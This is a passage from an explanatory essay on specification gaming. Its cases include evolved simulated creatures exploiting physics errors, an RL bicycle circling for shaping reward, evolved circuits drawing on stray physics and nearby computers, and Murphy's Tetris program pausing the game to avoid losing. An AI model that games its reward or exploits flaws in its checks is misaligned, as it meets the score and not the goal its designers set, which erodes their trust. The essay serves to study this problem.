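Suppose one creature pushes off once, glides 5 meters and stops, while another paddles steadily at 0.4 meters per second. The glider wins a 10-second test by 5 meters to 4, but loses a 50-second test by 20 meters to 5. Taylor and Massey thought that longer tests might have helped in some cases, but a single push was enough to beat the mostly random creatures of the early generations. Once the gliders had taken over, small mutations rarely led to a repeated stroke. Giving more weight to speed at the end of the test, which was Sims's remedy, helped, but the population still got stuck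 fairly often.

Other creatures began the test folded up and then unfolded in one direction. If a chain 8 meters long unrolls while one end stays in place, its middle ends up about 4 meters from where it began, though the creature hasn't traveled. Taylor and Massey tried scoring each creature by the body part that had moved least, which in this example would give zero. They concluded that there often seemed to be a way to score highly without the behavior they wanted. More careful scoring could presumably exclude each trick, but Taylor and Massey had wanted a system that needed only a general description of the goal, and every added rule made the description less general.

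Taylor and Massey's simulator also made physics errors. It usually advanced in steps of a twentieth of a second, longer than Sims's typical steps of at most a thirtieth. Some creatures moved with forces too great for it to resolve, so errors built up and the body parts appeared to fly off in random directions. They stopped the test when this happened or when a creature set off too many of the simulator's warnings. They wrote that an evolutionary algorithm would "almost inevitably" run into such weaknesses.

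Taylor and Massey's work is good independent support for Sims's general point that evolving creatures find the gaps in a score and the weak points of a simulator. It is weaker support for the claim that creatures benefit from those weak points, because Taylor and Massey do not say that the exploding creatures would have scored well. They had little time for land creatures and report none that toppled. Their work also can't test Hillis's remark, which is about different hardware.

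Taylor and Massey also describe two projects by other researchers. Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved crawlers in a simplified simulator and built some of them as real robots. The robots moved much as the simulated versions did, though their speeds and distances did not match exactly, so evolved movement does not always depend on a flaw in the simulation. Thomas Ray used the same MathEngine software, but he himself chose which creatures would reproduce, based on their looks. He deliberately kept some whose parts flew apart and came back together, behavior that Taylor and Massey screened out.

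### The bicycle that rode in circles

In reinforcement learning, reward shaping can produce the same kind of fault as a badly chosen fitness function.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, set a program two tasks, to balance a bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. They used an algorithm called Sarsa(λ). It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it compares that estimate with

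r + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It then moves the old estimate towards this figure. The setting λ determines how far the correction extends to earlier steps.

According to Branwen's summary, the program received rewards for keeping the bicycle upright and for moving it closer to the goal but no penalty for moving it away, and it learned to ride in a stable loop around the goal.

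Suppose the program earns one point for every meter the bicycle moves closer to the goal. The bicycle rides in a circle 40 meters across, whose center is 100 meters from the goal, so its distance from the goal varies between 80 and 120 meters. The table shows one lap, starting from the farthest point.

| Part of the lap | Points with no loss for moving away | Points if moving away costs one point per meter |
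|---|---|---|
| 120 m to 100 m | 20 | 20 |
| 100 m to 80 m | 20 | 20 |
| 80 m to 100 m | 0 | −20 |
| 100 m to 120 m | 0 | −20 |
| Whole lap | 40 | 0 |

Riding straight to the goal from 120 meters away earns 120 points, once. Each lap earns 40 points, so the circling bicycle is ahead after four laps. If later points count as much as earlier ones, a 1,000-point bonus for arriving would only delay this until the 29th lap. Discounting later points could make the bonus worth more than the laps, but the program would have to find the goal before it could earn the bonus, while circling earns points from the first lap.

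Branwen's summary needs a qualification, because a circle centered exactly on the goal would earn no reward for progress, as the distance to the goal never changes. The loop must have been off-center, and it didn't have to go around the goal at all, since a loop near the starting point would earn just as much reward.

In a contemporary report on the project, Randløv and Alstrøm say that they solved the combined problem of balancing and riding to the goal, so the circling was an earlier setback and not their final result. The circling is a clear case of specification gaming caused by reward shaping. Branwen remarks that such mistakes look obvious only after someone has seen the result. He also mentions Cook's 2004 bicycle, which learned to stay upright by spinning its handlebars.

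### The soccer player that vibrated

In another story, a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to go to the ball and "vibrate" against it, touching it as fast as possible. Branwen traces the story to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, which attributes it to David Andre and Astro Teller. Russell had also coauthored the textbook that warned about the cleaning agent that brought in its own dirt.

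This was reward shaping too. If each touch earns one point and a goal earns 100, a player that touches the ball ten times a second earns 600 points a minute without scoring a goal.

Salon (1999) reports that Andre and Teller, of Carnegie Mellon University, entered a team called Darwin United in the software league of the 1998 RoboCup, a robot soccer competition. They had produced the team by genetic programming, a kind of evolutionary algorithm that breeds computer programs. Nothing in these accounts connects the vibrating player to this team. If it did come from the project, it was a simulated player, not a physical robot, and evolution rather than reinforcement learning may have produced it.

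The story is therefore second-hand, but it is much more credible than the tank story because it names two people who had worked on this kind of program and could confirm it. It does not establish what the full reward was, how long the behavior lasted or what Andre and Teller did about it.

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

The 1999 paper also gives a general cure. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. When the program moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

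γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

in addition to the reward for the real task. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal in meters. If γ is 1, moving from 100 meters to 99 gives −99 − (−100), which is one point, and moving back costs one point.

For any loop through states s₁, s₂ and s₃ and back to s₁, the extra rewards with γ equal to 1 are

[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + [Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₃)] = 0.

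Each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total is zero however long the loop is. If the soccer player has a potential of 1 when it is touching the ball and 0 when it is not, it gains a point for each touch and loses that point when it stops touching the ball. Samuel's checkers score had a similar property, because gaining a piece and then losing one left the piece advantage unchanged.

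When γ is less than 1, the terms no longer cancel exactly around a loop, but the total still comes out the same for every policy. The discounted extra rewards from a starting state s₀ are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, and so on down the line. After n steps, what remains is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

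As n grows, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the program started, as long as the potentials stay within some limit. The shaping therefore adds the same amount to the value of every policy from that state, and whichever policy was best before is still best.

The cancellation can be hard to see in the individual rewards. If γ is 0.99 and the bicycle stands still 100 meters from the goal, it gets 0.99 × (−100) + 100, or one point, at each step for doing nothing. But later points count for less, so the discounted total for standing still forever is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100. The extra rewards for riding to the goal have the same discounted total, so standing still has no advantage.

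When runs can end, the designer must also give every final state a potential of zero. Take γ as 1 again, and suppose the bicycle starts 100 meters from the goal, rides to 60 meters away, and falls over. It receives 40 points for progress and another 60 for the fall, which takes it from a potential of −60 to 0. A bicycle that reaches the goal also receives 100 points in total, so the extra rewards favor neither outcome. The reward for the real task has to supply the prize for arriving and the penalty for falling.

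The extra rewards still help the program learn to ride the bicycle, because they come sooner than the prize. But the guarantee covers only the best policy, so a program with too little practice may still settle on a poor one, much as Taylor and Massey's populations got stuck with creatures that pushed off once.

The theorem also doesn't help when the underlying goal is wrong, because the ranking of policies is preserved whether or not it is what people want. Adding a potential for being close to the nearest dirt might help the dust robot learn to clean sooner, but emptying its bag would still score highest. If touching the ball were the soccer player's whole goal, vibrating would remain the best policy under any potential. If a creature reaches its highest speed by toppling, adding a potential for keeping its balance would not change that, and Sims's remedy of making the creature lie down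 first would still be necessary.

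## Evolved circuits that used the physics around them, 1996 to 2002

Sims had to stop his creatures from exploiting errors in his simulated physics. An engineer who tests every candidate circuit on real hardware doesn't have that problem, but the circuits can come to depend on anything physical that affects their score, including temperature, stray signals and other equipment in the room.

Two experiments by researchers from the University of Sussex are the standard examples. In one, a circuit told two tones apart with the help of components that had no wired path to its output. In the other, circuits that were supposed to generate a steady signal picked one up from nearby computers. The experimenters described both in technical papers within a few years, so there is much less doubt about what happened than about what it shows.

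### Scoring a design on the chip itself

Unlike an ordinary chip, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) has a circuit that the user can change after manufacture by loading a string of bits. The chip contains a grid of small cells, and the bits determine which logical function each cell computes and where its inputs come from. For example, a cell might output a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high.

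Digital designers simplify circuits by treating each voltage as one of two extremes, 0 or 1. The transistors in a cell can produce voltages in between, but they amplify so strongly that the output normally moves quickly to one extreme or the other. Loops need special care because a cell's output can travel around a loop and change the cell's own input before the output has settled. Designers therefore usually let signals pass around a loop only at the ticks of a clock. If they follow such rules, they can ignore the transistors and think in ones and zeros.

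A simulator that represents only ones and zeros leaves out the physical behavior of the transistors, so an evolutionary algorithm that scores its candidates there can find only circuits that work by logic. Adrian Thompson wanted to see what an algorithm would find without this restriction, so he loaded each candidate onto a real chip and measured its output voltage. He presented the results at a conference in 1996, and his paper, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, appeared in the proceedings the following year (Thompson, 1997).

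### Two tones and no clock

Thompson used a test version of the Xilinx XC6216, which had 4,096 cells in a square grid. He gave the algorithm a corner of 10 by 10 cells, in which each cell could exchange signals only with its immediate neighbors. Eighteen bits described each cell, so a complete design was a string of 1,800 bits, which allowed about 10⁵⁴² designs. None could damage the chip, so the algorithm could try any of them.

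The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Both were square waves, which switch between a high and a low voltage. Ideally, the output would stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 for the other.

Telling the two tones apart is easy with a clock, because a circuit can count the ticks while the input is high. Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal takes less than 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to pass through a cell, so even a chain of all 100 cells would delay it by less than 500 nanoseconds. The input stays high for 50,000 nanoseconds at a time during the faster tone and 500,000 during the slower one. Thompson reported that many people thought the task would be impossible.

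The algorithm started with 50 random strings of bits. In each generation it kept the best design unchanged and bred 49 others from parents chosen by rank, so that the best design had on average twice as many offspring as the middle one. It combined two parents 70 percent of the time and changed an average of 2.7 bits in each string.

### What the score rewarded

To test a design, Thompson's equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. During each burst, an instrument called an integrator added up the output voltage over time. The fitness was

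(1/10) × |k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings)|,

where k₁ is 1/30,730.746 and k₂ is 1/30,527.973.

Thompson doesn't give the reading for a steady 5 volts. The table uses an assumed value of 61,000, about twice the reading that the two constants suggest for a square wave that is high half the time.

| What the circuit does | Each 1 kHz reading | Each 10 kHz reading | Fitness |
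|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the input to the output | 30,731 | 30,528 | 0.00 |
| Is high 90% of the time for 1 kHz and 20% for 10 kHz | 54,900 | 12,200 | 0.69 |
| Gives a steady 5 volts for 1 kHz and 0 for 10 kHz | 61,000 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Gives 0 volts for 1 kHz and a steady 5 for 10 kHz | 0 | 61,000 | 1.00 |

The last two circuits do equally well because the formula ignores the sign of the difference. Thompson designed it this way because a task with more solutions is easier to solve.

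Thompson chose the odd constants so that a circuit that merely copied its input would score zero. Such a circuit is useless, but the integrator gave slightly different readings for the two square waves, so if both constants were 1, the copying circuit in the table would score about 101. A perfect circuit would score about 30,500 and a circuit with a constant output would score zero, so copying would score highest among the poor designs of the early generations. Thompson found that the population then got stuck on copying. This was a small case of specification gaming, and retellings seldom include it.

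An earlier version of the score had failed for a different reason. It recorded only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates 0 from 1, so small improvements did not raise it. The second circuit in the table shows why this matters, because it scores well but still makes frequent mistakes.

### From copying to a clean answer

The best of the first 50 designs gave a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. After 220 generations, the best design mostly copied its input, but added a ripple too fast for the chip's cells to produce by ordinary switching. By generation 1,100, the output was almost steady for the 1 kHz tone but still copied the 10 kHz one. By generation 1,400, the circuit instead produced strange waveforms that were mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would look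 "utterly absurd to a digital designer".

The last visible errors disappeared at about generation 4,100, and Thompson ran the algorithm for roughly another thousand generations without seeing any change. He took the best design of generation 5,000 as the final circuit. Its output was low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, the reverse of earlier in the run, and it switched between them with no delay he could see.

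Each test took five seconds, so testing 50 designs in each of 5,000 generations would take about 14 and a half days. This is consistent with Thompson's report that the experiment took two to three weeks.

### Cells with no path to the output

Thompson first traced every route by which a signal could reach the output. About half of the cells and wires had no such route, so in theory they could not affect the output.

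Thompson then tested this on the chip. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it (held its output at a constant 0 or 1), and measured the fitness again. It released the cell if the score fell, left it clamped otherwise, and then tried another. The program missed some cells in the top left corner because clamping any one of them had too small an effect, although clamping all of them did noticeable harm. For these cells, he watched the changing voltage on an oscilloscope for several minutes after each clamp.

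By his count, he was left with a working core of 32 cells. Some of the cells he could not clamp without harming the circuit had no connected path to the output, and he shaded these gray in his diagram. McDaniel (2007) counts five gray cells in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, a set of slides about the experiment.

The gray cells varied in importance. Clamping one in the top left corner caused only occasional stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping the one at the bottom right severely damaged the circuit's performance, even though no other cell used its result. Two active connections did pass through that cell on their way to other cells.

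Thompson suggested that the gray cells affected their immediate neighbors through the shared power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing voltage in one wire disturbs another nearby. He did not test either possibility in the paper.

### Heat, cold and another part of the chip

During the experiment, the chip's case was at 31°C, give or take 5 degrees. At that temperature, the finished circuit gave a steady 0 volts for frequencies below 1.6 kHz and a steady 5 volts for those above 4.5 kHz, which left a wide margin for error on both sides.

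Thompson heated the chip to 43°C by putting a 60-watt light bulb beside it, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. Both changes moved the range of frequencies in which the output switched. The output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts when the chip was hot, and the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts when it was cold. The circuit still gave the right answer most of the time, but it worked perfectly only within the 10-degree range in which it had evolved. Thompson thought nobody could reasonably expect more, because the circuit could measure time only through electrical properties that vary with temperature.

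Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 area of the same chip. The fitness of the best design fell by about 7 percent, but another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, which would take about seven hours, the population had a perfect design again. When he moved this population back to the original corner, its best design did worse there, but another worked perfectly.

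As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing each design on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring it on its performance across all of them. He warned that this might not succeed. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, report that he later built equipment for this kind of testing and called it the Evolvatron. Researchers at Sussex also evolved circuits to work in several areas of a programmable transistor array.

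### What the later analysis explained

Paul Layzell joined Thompson in a longer attempt to find out how the circuit worked. In *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999), they began by drawing the circuit as if every cell were an ordinary logic gate. The diagram had three linked parts, A, B and C, with several loops that broke the normal design rules.

The diagram was accurate whenever the input was high. Many of the gates could ignore one input depending on the value of the other. An AND gate, for example, gives 0 whenever either input is 0. When the input went high, a cascade of such gates cut all the loops in parts A and B, and every gate in those parts settled at a fixed value within 20 nanoseconds. Part C used its own loop to hold the output steady.

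The output changed only after the input went low at the end of a high pulse, and it reached the correct value for that pulse within 200 nanoseconds. The circuit was therefore measuring the length of each high pulse, and it could do so from a single pulse, although nothing in the circuit seemed to be happening while the input was high.

Thompson and Layzell checked this in several ways. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during a pulse, and when they routed internal signals to the outside one at a time, they saw no activity. They also built a detector for very short pulses out of two spare cells, in case something was circulating too briefly for them to see, and it found nothing.

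They had more success explaining what happened after the pulse. Once the input went low, the loops in part A began to oscillate, and how they oscillated in the first 100 nanoseconds depended on how long the pulse had lasted. Parts B and C turned this difference into a steady high or low output. The same effect was easier to see in an early ancestor of the circuit, the first design in the run to respond to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the length of the pulse.

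This also explained the gray cells. They all lay on or next to the path of the signals from part A to the other two parts, where small differences in delay were crucial. When Thompson and Layzell changed those delays in a simulation, the effect was similar to interfering with the gray cells.

They could not explain what stored the length of the pulse. They guessed that some unknown stray capacitance, an unintended ability of the chip's structure to hold charge, slowly charged or discharged while the input was high. Neither a simulation that included stray capacitance nor a copy they built from separate small chips reproduced the circuit's behavior. They ruled out heating within the chip, hidden signals and several other mechanisms.

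The most useful finding for an engineer was that each high pulse reset the whole circuit. A circuit with free-running loops might work for weeks and then suddenly behave differently, and the short tests used during evolution would never reveal this. Because the loops in this circuit restarted after every pulse, Thompson and Layzell judged such a change highly unlikely, even though they did not know what stored the time.

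### How popular accounts changed the circuit

Much of the popular story comes from a 1997 magazine article by Clive Davidson, reposted as *Creatures from primordial silicone*. Davidson wrote that the task appeared impossible for a human designer. A later summary that cites the article says that Thompson had no idea how the circuit worked, that it used 37 gates, and that it stopped working if five unconnected gates lost power.

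The first of these claims was nearly true in 1997 but has been out of date since 1999. The analysis left one important gap, but people who say that nobody could explain the circuit write as if none of it had been explained. The figure of 37 may come from adding the five gray cells to Thompson's 32. The claim about power is wrong, because Thompson held the cells' outputs constant without cutting their power. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) is closer to the paper when it says that some apparently unnecessary parts were essential to correct performance. Most of the gray cells, however, made only a small difference.

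The same summary says that the circuit used far fewer cells than any human engineer could have. Thompson had not tested it against human designs. He thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would need significantly more silicon, but added that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers".

The circuit was tuned to the piece of silicon it evolved on and did somewhat worse elsewhere, though people often claim that it couldn't work anywhere else at all. Moving it within the chip reduced the best design's fitness by about 7 percent, and Thompson and Layzell reported that its performance was "degraded" on another chip of the same model. A little more evolution could retune it to a new area.

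People also confuse this circuit with the evolved radio. One forum commenter remembered it as a radio, then corrected himself after looking up a source.

### The oscillators that were receivers

The radio came from experiments Layzell ran on a machine he had designed. In 2002, Bird and Layzell described the radio in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* and argued that the experiment had produced a new kind of sensor.

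Layzell's "evolvable motherboard" was a triangular grid of electronic switches into which he could plug components. A computer set the switches, which determined how the components were connected. The switches were semiconductor devices with some electrical effects of their own, so they could act as parts of a circuit as well as connect its components.

Layzell plugged in ten transistors and set out to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave. Oscillators usually get their timing from a capacitor that fills and empties through a resistor. Large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so he wanted to see if evolution could produce an oscillator without any.

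A network of transistors is very unlikely to oscillate by chance, and when Layzell rewarded only the frequency and size of an oscillation, evolution had nothing to work from. He therefore also gave credit for any output signal, even noise. This was a form of reward shaping. For a circuit with an average frequency f above 60 Hz, the fitness was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|),

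where a is the size of the signal, k is a constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency measurements. Below 60 Hz, a circuit got credit only for a. Layzell chose that limit so that the hum of the British mains supply, at 50 Hz, would not count as an oscillation.

The 20 measurements took only 2 milliseconds in total. Suppose a signal varies between 24 and 25 kHz in that time and averages 24.5. It gets 24/25 × 24.5/25, or about 94 percent, of the full credit for frequency, even if its frequency is completely different a moment later. The formula also does not take into account where the signal comes from.

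Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, with frequencies within 1 percent of the target. Bird and Layzell describe them as the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequencies. It was hard to establish how they worked. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent, and a simulation of the circuits did not oscillate.

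Some other circuits scored highly but, on an oscilloscope, gave only a weak signal whose frequency changed rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory, and that the waves happened to be steady enough over 2 milliseconds to score well. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. They led to an open switch whose very high electrical resistance let the circuit respond to extremely weak signals.

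The best evidence is for the circuits' sensitivity to their surroundings. When someone held a hand near one of them, its output voltage rose and stayed up, and it fell if the person was electrically grounded. A circuit that responds to a nearby hand could plausibly pick up a nearby computer. Bird and Layzell were more cautious about the radio signals, writing that "it seems" some circuits had amplified them. They don't report the obvious test of switching off the computers to see if the signal vanished. Their explanation fits the observations well, but it has less direct support than Thompson's finding about the gray cells, which he clamped one at a time.

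Other circuits depended on the laboratory in ways that Layzell did test. Some in earlier experiments worked only while his oscilloscope was plugged in, because current flowed through it to ground. When he simulated one with a resistance in place of the oscilloscope, the simulated circuit worked too. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They started again when he reloaded them, with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspected that the circuits needed an initial condition, such as a stored charge, that only that order produced.

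Retellings usually mention the radio and leave out the ten successful runs. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) repeated a press account quoting Bird, who thought there was "probably one sudden key mutation" that let the circuit pick up radio frequencies. "Radio" overstates what the circuit was, since it was an amplifier that could not tune in to a station. Dharna and colleagues call the episode cheating and describe a single circuit with a near-perfect score, while the 2002 paper describes several circuits with high scores.

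### Whether anything went wrong

Thompson's circuit did what he asked. He wanted to know whether an algorithm could use physical effects that designers normally suppress, and the gray cells were evidence that it could. The circuit's success depended on unplanned properties of the hardware, so it counts as an environment exploit, but Thompson had set up the experiment to allow this. Describing the circuit as a machine that took its instructions too literally misrepresents his purpose.

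The circuit would have failed as a product, because buyers expect a tone detector to work in a cold room and to behave like every other unit of the same model. The fitness function did not include either requirement, and the tests could not have measured them, because they all ran on one corner of one chip at nearly the same temperature. Thompson proposed varying these conditions, much as Dietterich advised photographing insects in random order.

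The receivers are a clearer case of specification gaming. Layzell wanted circuits that generated a wave, but the score measured only the output, so a circuit that picked up a wave from its surroundings could also score well. He had excluded one outside signal, the mains hum, but had not thought of the computers. A longer test would probably have removed some of the receivers by exposing their unsteady frequency. A metal enclosure around the board would have blocked the signals they picked up.

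Bird and Layzell emphasized what the receivers had achieved. They argued that a simulation could never have produced one, because the programmer has to decide beforehand which outside influences to include, and nobody would have included radio waves from a computer. They knew of only one earlier device that had acquired a sense its builder had not designed. In 1958 the cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated a dish of iron solution in which metal threads grew between electrodes. He rewarded useful behavior with more current, which allowed more growth, and in about half a day he could train the dish to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

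This is a fair argument about sensors, and it doesn't conflict with calling the receivers failed oscillators. Letting the circuits use their surroundings produced an unplanned aerial, but it also produced circuits that stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron. Bird and Layzell accepted this drawback and compared such circuits to organisms that have adapted to a very stable habitat.

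### Repetitions on newer chips

Few people could try to repeat Thompson's work, because Xilinx soon discontinued the chip. Unusually, the company had published what every configuration bit in it did. Whitley and colleagues explain that manufacturers later kept this information secret and encrypted the configuration files, so researchers could no longer evolve circuits bit by bit. This became possible again after programmers worked out the file format for a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40, and presented it at a hackers' congress in 2015.

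Whitley and colleagues used 96 blocks of this chip to repeat an earlier experiment in which Thompson had evolved an oscillator that pulsed every millisecond. Their score was 1/|f − n|, where f is the target number of pulses and n the number counted in one second. The score reached its maximum within 100 generations.

But the pulses were irregular, and the frequency drifted by up to 100 Hz from the target. This may be partly because the score counted pulses without regard to their spacing. If the target is 1,000, a thousand pulses crowded into half a second score as well as a thousand evenly spaced ones. Whitley and colleagues also considered the length of the test and the finer structure of modern chips as possible causes.

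Whitley and colleagues then loaded the evolved oscillator onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third gave a different signal at about 30 kHz. When they heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose greatly before the output fell to zero, and it returned to normal as the chip cooled. These results are closer to the popular claim about Thompson's circuit than his own were. But they moved only their best design, whereas Thompson moved a whole population and found that another member already worked well in the new location.

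Even a circuit designed by hand behaved differently from chip to chip. A simple oscillator loaded onto four chips at room temperature ran at frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6 percent. Ordinary digital designs tolerate such differences because a clock gives every signal time to arrive. An unclocked circuit has no such margin unless its tests include several chips.

Whitley and colleagues were still working on the tone discriminator in 2021. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported one evolved on an iCE40. The work followed Thompson's experiment, but with modern equipment that could reconfigure the chip over 130 times as fast as earlier approaches. This is the closest repetition so far. It supports Thompson's main result, that evolution on a real chip can solve the task, but the iCE40 has a different internal structure, so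 the new circuit may tell the tones apart in a different way.

Later work has used unclocked circuits for other purposes. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) also scores evolving networks on a real FPGA, and reports that they don't always respond to the same input in exactly the same way. *Massively Parallel Reinforcement Learning with a Chaotic Reconfigurable Clockless Chip* (2026) uses the chaotic behavior of unclocked logic on an ordinary FPGA to compute. Neither paper repeats the tone experiment, and their results can't show what stored the length of a pulse in Thompson's circuit, because that would require work on one of the discontinued chips.

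## The program that paused Tetris, 2013

Tom Murphy VII, a programmer with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, wrote software that played games for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES). It ran them in an emulator, a program that imitates the console, and relied on each game responding to the same button presses in exactly the same way every time. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) reported that the software played the opening levels of Super Mario Bros. well and Tetris terribly. Just before it would have lost at Tetris, it paused the game and left it paused.

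Murphy wrote two programs. One, learnfun, worked out an objective from a recording of him playing a game. The other, playfun, searched for button presses that would score higher on that objective. The software had not practised Tetris, and Murphy had not told it to avoid losing, though people often tell the story as one of a machine that learned to avoid losing by refusing to play.

### Finding the numbers that go up

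The NES has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, and each byte holds a number from 0 to 255. Games usually keep important information in fixed bytes. In Super Mario Bros., one byte holds the number of lives, another the world and a third the level. Murphy assumed that winning always makes some of these numbers go up, so learnfun searches for bytes that rose while he played and doesn't use the picture or sound.

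Learnfun compares groups of bytes because a single byte can fall even when the player makes progress. For example, a player who finishes World 1-4 moves on to World 2-1, so the level number drops from 4 to 1. Learnfun compares the groups in lexicographic order, the way a dictionary orders words. It starts with the first byte in each group and moves to the next only if all the earlier bytes are equal. The table gives invented readings from four moments in a game.

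| Moment | World | Level | Position on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 180 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 95 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The position falls from A to B, and the level falls from C to D. But if the program compares the world first, then the level, then the position, every row is greater than the one before it.

Learnfun builds such an ordering one byte at a time. It looks only at the steps during which the bytes it has already picked stay the same. A new byte qualifies if it never falls in those steps and rises in at least one. When several bytes qualify, learnfun picks one at random, and it stops when none do. At first all three steps count, and only the world qualifies. The world stays at 1 from A to B and from B to C. In those two steps the position falls once but the level never does, so the level comes next. That leaves only the step from B to C, where the position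 rises, so the position comes third.

Almost any such rule fails briefly in real play, for example when Mario steps back to get around an obstacle. Murphy therefore had learnfun produce more than 90 orderings from different parts of the recording and give each one a weight. The weight is nearly 1 if the ordering's value is lowest at the start of the recording and highest at the end, and zero if the value ends lower than it started.

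This rule also rewards counters that only track time, such as those a game keeps in memory for the number of frames shown or the position in the music. A counter that climbs throughout the recording gets nearly the full weight, although it would climb just as fast if the player did nothing. It is a wrong cue, like the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs.

In *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, a thread on TASVideos, a forum for people who use emulators to construct very fast playthroughs, Patashu suggested gradually reducing the weight of numbers that rise whatever happens. But Patashu noted that such a counter might stop when the character is dying, which would make it a useful warning.

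### Searching with saved games

The NES reads its eight buttons 60 times a second, so each frame has 256 possible inputs. Murphy first had the program try all 256, restoring a saved copy of the game after each, and keep whichever raised the objective most. At best, Mario twitched in place, because a single frame's input rarely changes anything by the next frame.

Murphy then cut his own recorded play into ten-frame chunks, called motifs, and had playfun build its moves from them. This made the search far more manageable. It also let playfun pause some games, because Murphy had pressed Start to get through the menus, and Start pauses the game once play has begun.

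Playfun keeps 40 "futures", sequences of button presses lasting 50 to 800 frames, or at most about 13 seconds. In each round, it takes the first ten frames of every future as a possible next move. To test each move, it makes the move from the saved game, plays out each of the 40 futures after it, and compares the memory at the end with the memory at the start. It then commits to the move with the best results, discards the worst futures, and replaces them with random sequences or altered copies of the best future.

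Each round, the program tries 40 moves with 40 futures each, or 1,600 trials. If the futures average 425 frames, it emulates about 700,000 frames for every ten frames of play. Even with a dozen parallel processes on a fast desktop computer, Murphy's search took about an hour to produce 16 seconds of play.

When playfun scores a move, it counts only the futures in which the objective rises. Murphy reasoned that a player who knows of a good sequence doesn't have to follow a bad one.

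### Mario, karate and Bubble Bobble

Murphy developed the software on Super Mario Bros. and then ran it on other games with the same settings. Mario finished World 1-1 every time, and World 1-2 in each of about three attempts with the latest version. In one place he bounced off an enemy above him, because the game counts any contact as a stomp if Mario is moving downward.

Mario then jumped into the first easy pit in World 1-3. Murphy thought this was probably the best future playfun had found. The number of lives wasn't part of the objective, and dying moved him back only one screen.

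The Karate Kid went badly for a different reason. A player wins a fight by reducing the opponent's health, but learnfun can only follow numbers that go up. The automated fighter used up his strongest kicks right away and often punched when nobody was near. He still got further than Murphy had in the recording.

In Bubble Bobble the player controls a dinosaur that traps monsters in bubbles. Playfun wasted several lives early on, apparently because dying was a quick way back to the corner where the dinosaur starts. On its last life it paused the game for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, while it tried one set of futures after another. Eventually it found a random sequence that looked good, resumed the game and killed three monsters in quick succession.

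### The last decision in Tetris

Playfun took several seconds to start Tetris because it kept entering the menu and going back to the title screen. Murphy said it placed the pieces "worse than random". He suggested this was because the game awards a few points for every piece that lands, so stacking pieces as fast as possible looked like progress.

Completing rows would have earned more, but a way to do it was much harder to find. A row is ten squares wide and each piece has four squares, so the first row takes at least three well-placed pieces. Playfun would have had to find those placements among sequences of random motifs lasting no more than 13 seconds, and it never completed a row. As the stack neared the top, Playfun played slightly better, probably because some of the futures now reached the end of the game.

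Murphy gives no figures for the final decision, so the table uses invented ones. It assumes that orderings with a total weight of 8 follow the points and other numbers that the game resets after a loss, and that an ordering with a weight of 1 follows a frame counter. Each entry is positive if the ordering rises and negative if it falls.

| What happens next | Numbers reset by a loss | Frame counter | Total |
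|---|---|---|---|
| The piece lands on the left and the game ends | −8 | +1 | −7 |
| The piece lands on the right and the game ends | −8 | +1 | −7 |
| The game stays paused | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| For comparison, a completely frozen memory | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program scores unchanged game memory higher than any placement of the piece, and it scores a pause slightly higher still because one counter keeps running.

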